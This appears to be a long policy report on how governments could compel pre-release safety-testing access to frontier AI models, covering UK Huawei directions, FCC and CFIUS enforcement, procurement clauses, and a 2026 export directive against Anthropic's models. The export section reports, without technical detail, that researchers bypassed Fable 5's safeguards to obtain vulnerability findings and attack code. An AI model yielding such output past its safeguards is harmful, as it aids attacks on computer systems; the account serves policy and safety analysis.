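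UK ministers designated Huawei in October 2022 and gave directions to 35 operators, including some that did not use its equipment. The *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* requires them to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, with earlier deadlines for the most sensitive parts. From 14 April 2023, it also allowed operators to use the remaining Huawei equipment only if it had first been evaluated under an approved arrangement, which in practice meant by HCSEC. The operator also had to reasonably conclude that the equipment was at least comparable in quality and security to other vendors' products.

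Huawei could now lose sales because of a bad evaluation. The same rule covers software updates, except emergency patches, so Huawei could not pass one evaluation and then freely change the product. If HCSEC stopped being effective, ministers expected to make the operators responsible for the evaluations. Operators must also take all reasonable steps to help the NCSC test Huawei equipment in their networks. One weakness is that the operator judges whether the equipment is good enough, and an operator that has already paid for it has a reason to be lenient.

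ISPreview's *Gov Hands Huawei Legal Notices to UK Mobile and Broadband ISPs* (2022) reports that operators who miss the deadlines could face fines under the Act of up to 10% of turnover or £100,000 a day. Ministers can have Ofcom, the communications regulator, collect information on whether operators comply.

The law firm Wiggin lists the same maximum fines for breaches of the Act's general security duties, but a lower maximum of £10 million, or £50,000 a day, for withholding information. An operator with a turnover of £5 billion could face a fine of £500 million for a serious security failure and £10 million for refusing to disclose it. An AI law should avoid that gap, for the same reason that Congress attached such serious consequences to refusing an FDA inspection. Ofcom can also order interim steps while it investigates, a power that would help an evaluator facing a launch date.

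The UK government's *Proposals to issue a designation notice and designated vendor direction for Huawei* (2022) summarises Huawei's objections to the restrictions, including that its products already faced more scrutiny than its competitors' and that the government could not show they were any worse. The second objection has some force, since no similar laboratory published other vendors' faults. Ministers had other reasons to act, including Chinese state influence and American sanctions, but they also cited the board's reports from 2018 to 2021. Huawei had paid for inspections that helped the government justify removing it. AI developers may notice this, and a government that wants voluntary access could reassure them by testing their competitors to the same standard.

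A British AI law could copy telecoms law by binding customers. It could forbid banks or hospitals from using a frontier model for certain purposes until AISI had evaluated it, and British courts could enforce the rule against them. Enforcing such a rule on the general public would be much harder, since telecoms has a few dozen large operators and AI models have millions of users.

### China Telecom's letter of assurances

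American agencies have long obtained written promises from foreign-owned phone companies and made them conditions of the companies' permission to operate. Under section 214 of the Communications Act of 1934, a carrier needs authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to run interstate or international lines. The FCC consults the security agencies about foreign owners and can attach conditions to the authorisation.

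China Telecom Americas, a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company, made such a promise in 2007. In a "letter of assurances" to the Justice Department, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Department of Homeland Security, it promised to take "all practicable measures" to prevent unauthorised access to American communications and records. It also promised to notify the agencies whenever it did anything that required an application to the FCC. The FCC gave these promises more force by making compliance an express condition of the company's international authorisations.

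In April 2020 several government departments recommended that the FCC revoke the authorisations. The FCC asked the company to explain why it should keep them, took two rounds of written argument and one of public comment, and revoked the authorisations in November 2021. It cited the risk that the Chinese government would use the company for spying or sabotage, and the company's breaches of the letter. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022) and held that each reason was sufficient by itself.

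The court accepted that there were two breaches, the first involving American records. China Telecom had said it would tell the government before storing any of them abroad, but it stored some abroad at times in 2013 and 2014 and didn't disclose this until 2016. In March 2021, staff in foreign offices, including in China, could still access American records through a shared database. The court deferred to the FCC's view that a company taking "all practicable measures" would have prevented this.

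The second breach was failing to tell the three agencies about two applications to the FCC for signalling codes, which identify a carrier's equipment on international networks. China Telecom argued that it had to report only "material" applications. The court disagreed because "material" described changes to the facts in the letter, not applications. The company also argued that its breaches were not "egregious" enough for revocation. The court agreed with the government that they were, and added that the FCC did not need egregious misconduct to revoke an authorisation.

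China Telecom wanted more of the evidence, a live hearing, and a chance to correct its conduct. The court held that the company was entitled only to the written process it had received. The important facts were undisputed, so a hearing would have added little, and the company could not change the fact that the Chinese government owned it.

For an evaluator, the court's treatment of vague wording is the most encouraging part. A phrase like "all practicable measures" is hard to enforce in an ordinary agreement, but here the court deferred to a regulator's interpretation. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the general rule that courts defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Courts may also become less willing to defer on agreements, so drafters cannot count on the same deference. Revocation itself has survived so far, and that December the Ninth Circuit upheld a similar decision against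 another Chinese carrier in *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024), with one judge dissenting.

The FCC's order also took effect while the appeal was pending. China Telecom had to stop the services covered by its authorisations by January 2022, eleven months before the court ruled, so it could not profit from a long appeal as Makena's owner had from its hearing. But the FCC took 19 months after the departments' recommendation to issue the order, and by then about five years had passed since the company admitted that it had stored records abroad. The government seems to have tolerated the known breach until its policy towards China hardened.

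The authorisation also had limits. In a letter to Senator Marco Rubio, the FCC acknowledged that China Telecom planned to continue selling private lines to businesses, a service the company argued did not need authorisation. An AI developer could try the same argument if a licence covered public release but not sales to selected corporate customers.

In 2019 the FCC had also rejected an application from China Mobile, a newcomer, because the Chinese government could influence the company, as the D.C. Circuit (2023) recounts in a later case. The refusal cut off no one's service, because China Mobile had no American customers under that authorisation.

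### T-Mobile's $60 million penalty

Revocation is a credible threat against a company whose loss the government would accept. The US government would find it much harder to shut down one of the country's three national mobile networks or a leading AI developer. T-Mobile's case shows what the government does instead.

T-Mobile's controlling shareholder is Deutsche Telekom, a German company, so its merger with its American rival Sprint needed clearance from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). CFIUS is a group of government agencies, chaired by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments for security risks. It can clear a deal on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement, a binding set of promises about matters such as data storage and who may see sensitive information. If they refuse, CFIUS can ask the president to block the deal. T-Mobile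 signed its agreement in 2018 and completed the merger in 2020.

In August 2024 CFIUS disclosed that it had fined T-Mobile $60 million, its largest penalty until then. CFIUS found that in 2020 and 2021 T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data and had not reported some of the incidents promptly, which delayed the government's investigation. T-Mobile blamed technical problems during the merger. The company said the problems had affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests, and that the data had never left the law enforcement community.

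CFIUS could punish late reporting as well as the failure to protect the data. An AI access agreement also needs penalties for late reporting, because evaluators depend on the developer to tell them that a new model exists or that a test version has changed. The fine was less than 0.1% of T-Mobile's 2023 revenue of about $79 billion, and it came about three years after the breaches.

The permission behind T-Mobile's promises gave the government less lasting leverage than China Telecom's authorisation did. China Telecom needed its authorisation every day, so the FCC could threaten to withdraw it at any time. T-Mobile needed clearance only once, for a merger that would have been extremely disruptive to undo by the time of the breaches, so the government had to rely mainly on fines. A government that attaches test access to a one-off approval, such as permission for a merger or a data centre,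 would lose leverage afterwards, as the FDA did once it had approved a drug. It would keep more leverage if the developer needed approval for each new model.

CFIUS could in principle use a national security agreement to get access to AI models, for example when a foreign fund buys a large stake in a developer. But the terms have to address a risk from that deal, and if the developer's investors are all American, CFIUS has no deal to review.

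## Access through government purchasing contracts

The US Department of War (the Pentagon) had some of the access that a purchasing contract can give an evaluator, because it tested each new Claude model from Anthropic before using it in operations. But it tested only the models it was buying, and in 2026 it stopped working with Anthropic because of a dispute over how it could use them.

### Where a buyer can put the duty

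A buyer has the most influence before signing a contract, while the developer still wants the sale. An agency could make access a condition for bidding, for example by accepting bids only from developers that have given CAISI 20 working days of access to their latest frontier model. It could then exclude a developer that refused without having to prove a breach of contract.

Purchasing law limits such conditions. American agencies may generally restrict competition only as far as their needs require. The UK's Procurement Act 2023 allows conditions of participation only if they are a proportionate way to check that a supplier can perform the contract. A health agency buying software to draft appointment letters would struggle to justify requiring bidders to submit to bioweapons tests of every model they train. A defence ministry that expects to adopt each new model has a better argument, because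 it will depend on models that don't exist yet.

Once the contract is signed, the buyer relies on its clauses for access. An acceptance test lets the buyer check a product before having to accept and pay for it, and a new-version clause repeats the check whenever the supplier replaces the model. An audit right lets the buyer inspect the supplier's records. Standard American audit clauses mainly cover costs and prices, but a buyer could extend one to the developer's own safety tests.

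An agency can withhold payment if the developer refuses a test, but this works best if the contract specifies how much of the payment depends on access. Otherwise, a developer whose current model works well can argue that it has earned its full fee. Suppose an agency spends $50 million a year on a model and withholds 10% of each payment unless CAISI certifies that testing went ahead. A developer that cancels its tests for a year would lose $5 million without the agency having to sue.

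The buyer can also end the contract. The US government can usually do this for its own convenience, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong, as long as it pays for work already done. For a serious breach, it can also debar the supplier from new federal contracts, typically for up to three years. Debarment requires notice and a chance to respond, and officials may use it only to protect the government, not to punish the supplier. All these remedies pressure the developer to provide the model, but the evaluator can't test it until the developer does.

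### Why ordinary clauses miss the launch

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon tested Claude. A deployed Claude model does not change, so upgrading means replacing it with a newly trained one. For each new model, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies ran security tests and compared the model's answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic did not supervise the tests and could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so this arrangement would suit any evaluator whose questions are classified.

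These tests began only once Anthropic had a finished model to supply. The standard American terms for commercial purchases have the same limit. They let officials test what the seller has "tendered for acceptance", and a developer does not tender a model it is still training. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported the company's statement that the Pentagon could test models before deployment, but "deployment" meant installation on the Pentagon's systems. Such a test can finish months after the public has started using the same model.

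The customer may also get a different version of the model from the one sold to the public. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version, which refused some of its prompts. Testing Claude Gov can help show what a model can do, but not whether the safeguards on the public version work. An ordinary contract also doesn't require the customer to share its test results with CAISI, and the confidentiality terms may forbid sharing them.

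### A clause an evaluator could use

An evaluator needs a duty that does not depend on which product the buyer has ordered. A clause might read:

> During this contract and for twelve months afterwards, the supplier must give CAISI, or any successor, at least 30 days' access to every frontier model that it or an affiliate trains, whether or not the buyer has ordered that model. Access must include a version without safeguards and the launch candidate. Nobody else outside the company may use the model until the 30 days have passed. CAISI may share its findings with other agencies. The buyer may withhold 10% of every payment while the supplier is in breach. A supplier that does not train the model itself must obtain the same promises from the developer.

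The contract would also have to define "frontier model" by a measurable threshold. The twelve-month extension stops a developer from escaping the duty by letting the contract expire just before a launch. The last sentence matters because agencies often buy models through other companies. The Pentagon got Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners, and a partner's promise does not by itself bind Anthropic.

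CAISI also needs a role in running the contract. In a federal purchase, the buying agency's contracting officer normally enforces the terms and can appoint a representative to monitor performance. The officer should appoint someone from CAISI to monitor this clause. The officer should also check any term that gives the supplier time to fix a breach before the buyer can act. If the supplier has 30 days, it can cancel the test and launch the model before that period ends.

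A developer will reasonably object that a customer for one product should not control the launch of all its others. A small customer will probably have to drop the ban on early release, but it may still get the testing period and the payment term.

### American rules and draft clauses

Three memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, cover AI that agencies buy or use, but none gives CAISI a right to unreleased models. M-25-21 (April 2025) requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it. An agency without access to the model itself can test it by sending questions to the service and studying the answers. M-25-22 (April 2025) covers purchasing, including the protection of government data and the risk of depending on one vendor. M-26-04 (December 2025) deals with political bias in language models.

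The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, went further in March 2026 with a draft clause meant for every GSA contract for AI capabilities, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The law firm Fox Rothschild (2026) pointed out that GSA could add the clause to existing contracts as well as new ones. The clause would also have overridden the sellers' own terms of service, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

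GSA postponed the clause that month and published a narrower version on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new version dropped a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". The new version also protected trade secrets and gave contractors notice and time to fix a breach before GSA could terminate for cause. It was still a proposal in late July, when *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reviewed it.

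The June version of the clause applies when a large language model will process government data under a contract. It would not give CAISI access to an unreleased model that no agency uses, because that model does not process government data. But its treatment of suppliers would be worth copying. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the clause's duties pass down the whole supply chain, including to developers that have not signed the main contract.

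The Pentagon had more freedom in July 2025, when it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It used "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most purchasing rules, so its officials could have negotiated almost any access term. Anthropic's two-year agreement was meant to integrate AI across the department. There is no public sign that any of the four agreements gives CAISI access to a model before release.

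| Rule or agreement | Status | What it covers | Does CAISI get a model before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memoranda | Issued in 2025 | AI that agencies buy or use | No |
| GSA clause, June version | Proposed | Language models that process government data | No |
| Pentagon agreements of 2025 | Signed | AI work for the Pentagon | No public sign of it |
| CAISI's own agreements | Signed, apparently voluntary | Models before and after release | Yes, while the developer cooperates |

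In spring 2026, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, the White House cyber office was drafting a broader framework under which the Pentagon would safety-test models before federal, state or local governments deployed them. This too would have tied testing to government use, but the June executive order set up the voluntary framework instead.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

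American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's usage policy for these agencies allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract terms. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

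In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to label it a supply-chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without the limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February.

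The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law blog Notice & Comment observes that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but chose a rarely used power.

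Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the two rulings together meant that Anthropic could not take Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and that defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

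In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand and exceeded section 3252, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, had written to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with his claim that the company was a hostile threat. Her ruling still allowed the Pentagon to choose another supplier by lawful means. A week later, the commerce secretary said that Anthropic had resolved its issues with the administration, but Michael replied that the designation still stood, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Says Its Anthropic Ban Is On, Despite Lutnick Remarks* (2026).

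On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, in an opinion that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes in detail. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that no bad motive is needed. Anthropic has no remote off switch, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the act was about deception and sabotage, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits on use.

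On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending on 20 November, and the designation under the 2018 act remained in force.

### Who had leverage, and what the government lost

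The Pentagon and Anthropic could each do without the other, at least for a while. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Anthropic risked an agreement worth up to $200 million rather than allow two more uses of Claude. It still did not accept the Pentagon's terms when it estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

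A contract failed to change Anthropic's mind about autonomous weapons, and it would not sway a developer that objected as strongly to outside testing. But few developers do, and the largest American ones already let CAISI test their models without payment. A contract may therefore be enough to keep a busy or mildly reluctant developer from cancelling testing.

Having rival vendors helped the Pentagon because a buyer can replace Claude with another company's model and get much of the same work done. It would not help an evaluator such as CAISI, which cannot learn what Anthropic's next model will do by testing OpenAI's.

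Cutting off Anthropic also created problems for the government. Within days, agencies including the Treasury and the State Department moved to drop Claude. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities that several agencies wanted to use for defence. MeriTalk reported that Michael called Mythos a "national security moment" but ruled out Anthropic as a Pentagon vendor. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly started using a preview version anyway. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that an export directive in June was not thought to affect the agency's use of the model. By May, the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around the designation.

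Accounts differ on whether the Pentagon formally ended its agreement with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, but the government's lawyers argued in California that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. Either way, a department that is removing Claude has little reason to test the next version, so by excluding Anthropic the Pentagon probably also ended its own access as a customer.

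CAISI continued its testing, and in April it was examining Mythos's hacking abilities, according to a Politico report relayed by Invezz (2026). Several other Commerce Department offices had removed Anthropic's products from their systems weeks earlier. CAISI's access came from its own agreement with Anthropic. If that access had been a clause in the Pentagon's contract, CAISI could have lost it in a dispute about weapons and surveillance.

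The episode doesn't prove that testing would survive a full ban, because Lin had suspended the president's order about three weeks before the report. Anthropic also had a strong reason to cooperate while it was asking judges to find that it posed no threat. A government that wants to protect its testing should keep the access agreement separate from the purchase, or at least specify that the access clause survives termination. Any order to stop using a company's products should also exempt safety tests.

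The D.C. Circuit's ruling could give the Pentagon more leverage in future negotiations. Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. An official might threaten to apply the label to a developer that refused a test. But the majority relied on Anthropic's ability to limit what Claude does for the Pentagon, which is different from withholding an unreleased model from CAISI. If the developer publicly criticized the government when it refused, it could also argue retaliation, as Anthropic did successfully in California.

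### What procurement can do for an evaluator

The main advantage of purchasing contracts is speed. Hegseth needed only a memorandum to demand a new term in every Pentagon AI contract, and he or a successor could demand CAISI testing the same way, which would bind every developer that signed. Contracts also work across borders. A British ministry can buy from a Californian company under English law and require access for AISI in the contract, without waiting for Parliament.

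A buyer also has a good reason to ask for testing. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon, arguing that a company may decline government business but a supplier of critical technology should not keep control over lawful military uses. Judges and commentators disagree about how far that principle extends. Testing is easier to accept because it leaves the developer's limits on use in place and lets the buyer learn what it is getting. Lin noted that the government's record did not explain why the Pentagon's own tests would fail to catch hidden biases in a new model.

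A developer can still decline to sell, and one that earns nearly all its money from businesses and consumers would lose little by it.

An agency that depends on a model cannot quickly stop using it, which weakens its threat to end the contract. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. If a developer cancels a test two weeks before launch, a threat to leave in six months will not get the test reinstated. A larger contract gives the developer more to lose, but it usually also means that more of the agency's work relies on the model. The agency can keep a second supplier ready, which M-25-22's guidance on dependence already supports. It can also withhold payments, which penalizes the developer without interrupting the agency's own work.

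Buyers also have other priorities. In 2026 the Pentagon used its leverage to get permission for wider uses of Claude, and GSA gave up its broad licence between March and June. A purchasing officer who needs a model by the end of the financial year will be tempted to trade away a clause that mainly benefits CAISI. OMB could make the clause harder to trade away by requiring it in all large AI contracts and allowing only senior officials to waive it.

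## Access as a condition of a licence

A developer can turn down a government contract if it dislikes the terms, but it cannot so easily avoid a licence that the law requires it to have to do business. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department demanded an export licence for two Anthropic models, and within hours Anthropic had taken both offline worldwide. The demand was effective, but it did not require Anthropic to give the government access to the models, and its legal basis was doubtful.

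### Why refusing gains nothing

If the only penalty for refusing a test is a fine, a developer may profit by refusing. Suppose that skipping the test lets a developer launch two weeks earlier, which is worth $200 million to it. If the fine is $50 million and the developer sees a 50% chance of having to pay it, refusal costs $25 million on average and leaves the developer $175 million better off. At those odds, the fine would have to exceed $400 million to make refusal unprofitable. If the law instead requires a licence to launch, and the licence requires the test, a developer that refuses the test cannot lawfully launch the model.

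The developer could still launch without a licence, so the government also needs fines, court orders or prosecutions to enforce the licence requirement. But its case would be much easier to prove, because it would only have to show that the model is on sale without a licence, without arguing about whether a ten-day test was "adequate access". Cloud providers, app stores and large customers also help to enforce the rule, because they rarely want to handle an unlicensed product.

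A licence can cover a company or a single model. If it covers the company, the obvious penalty for a missed test is to revoke permission for everything the company sells, which officials will hesitate to do. If each model needs its own licence, officials can withhold one without affecting the company's other products. Developers will worry that a slow evaluator could delay a harmless model for months. Legislators can address this by having the licence granted automatically if the evaluator does not finish within, say, 30 days. The 30 days should start only once the evaluator has working access, because otherwise a developer could get its licence by delaying that access.

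No US law requires a general licence to release a model, and Executive Order 14409 disclaims one. The administration has shown little sign of wanting to change this. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the launch of an industry accord in September, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

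Developers do need permission for other things, such as exporting controlled technology, building on public land or entering a foreign market. A government can try to make model testing a condition of one of these permissions, but the condition then applies only to developers that seek that permission. The condition also has to fit the purpose of the law that requires the permission. An export agency could plausibly require a test of how a model might help a foreign army, but it would have trouble justifying a test for bias in hiring.

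### The export directive of June 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale, while the less restricted Mythos 5 went only to selected partners. The partners used it to defend computer systems.

The US government had access to Fable 5 before its launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes thousands of hours of test attacks on the model's safeguards by US officials, AISI, private testers and the company's own staff. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had also approved the launch.

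Researchers at Amazon then bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both his account and Anthropic's position that the bypass was narrow and the flaws minor. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code.

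At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before sending either model abroad or giving any "foreign person" access, "wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

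Anthropic's technical staff were at the Commerce Department by Monday and, according to the person close to the company, had met officials almost every day since the government first made contact. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what standard he had applied, whether other models could do the same things, and whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily.

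Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which cleared Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it was the version with stronger safeguards. That makes some sense because export controls are mainly about who receives a product, and officials could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

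Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique over 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

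A licence changes a developer's incentives. Anthropic lost money every day its best products were off the market, so it had good reason to build the fix quickly and help CAISI check it. Under a voluntary agreement, it could have kept selling Fable 5 while it argued about Amazon's report.

### OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 Sol

The White House offices for cyber security and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners approved by the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed it on 24 June with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved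 it.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol two days later, on the day Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that only about 20 customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol at first. OpenAI complied but objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

OpenAI had not received a licence requirement. Axios's source said the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of a similar letter cannot be the whole explanation. But that fear must have made the request harder to refuse, because OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose its two best models in an evening, and both companies were considering selling shares to the public.

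The arrangement lasted beyond one launch. In July, CNBC reported that the government now had to approve the organisations on both companies' early-access lists, which the companies had previously chosen themselves. The White House still called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that officials were deciding company by company who got new models, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

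### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, can use one to tell a single company that it now needs a licence, without first making a public rule. BIS has often used these letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026), the tool is familiar but the breadth of this order is unprecedented.

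The letter cited two provisions:

- 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b) lets BIS require a licence when an item might be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

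Both require an export. When someone in Toronto types a question into Fable 5, the model runs on a server and only the answer crosses the border. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control.

| Possible export | Whom a licence rule would affect | Argument for Commerce | Argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who handle them, or anyone abroad who gets a copy | The weights are the technology itself | Ordinary users never receive them |
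| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive, for example, attack code | They may be information needed to develop or use controlled items | The letter named no such items and covered harmless answers too |
| Any remote use | Every foreign user | Dangerous answers may get past the filters | BIS has long treated remote use of software as no export |

Commerce needed the last theory, which is the weakest, to justify what it did. The rules also treat some transfers inside the United States as exports if they "release" technology or source code to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt releases anything, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

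The government could reply that users can extract a good deal through questions alone. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But a skilled programmer can also reconstruct something like a program's source code from its object code, the form a computer runs. The same rules still do not count showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Harvard Law Review argues that, by that logic, the risk of distillation should not make a chatbot's reply a release.

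BIS's past advice is an even bigger problem. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have relied on to let foreigners use American software remotely without a licence. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when the law firm wrote. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

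The two provisions also fit the order badly. The first concerns military intelligence in named countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including a Canadian lawyer and Anthropic's foreign researchers. Mayer Brown grants that the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for fearing foreign military use. That would support a control on users in China or Russia much better than one on users everywhere.

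The difficulty with the second provision is procedural. In their June letter, the four House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 sets out for identifying emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that "is informed" letters do not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer may be enough for the first provision, but it does not explain how the department met the second's procedural requirements.

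Rozenshtein, writing before the letter's text was public, still called the government's authority "plausible". Congress gave the Commerce Department broad powers, and judges are often reluctant to second-guess national security decisions. Under 50 U.S.C. 4821, most of the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court also do not apply, so a challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution. Based on the public arguments, Commerce could probably control the weights, but a worldwide ban on remote use looks hard to defend.

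A new rule in November left the question open. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other restricted countries, but it does not control conversations with a model. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on remote access without entirely reversing it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule also deleted the export category for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the bureau had never enforced. That category was the published control that would have fitted a frontier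 model best.

### The lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and did not challenge it in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued the US government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes the company's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use the model. Legion argued that the order went beyond what the 2018 act and other laws allow, and asked the judge to cancel it.

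Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). No judge decided whether a prompt is an export, and the department could send the same letter to another company at any time.

The next dispute could easily end the same way. A company that ignores the letter to test its legality risks prosecution. If it obeys, it loses its product immediately, which gives it a strong reason to settle. A court is also unlikely to reach a final ruling within eighteen days. If the government always lifts the order before a court rules, it can benefit from a weak legal theory for years.

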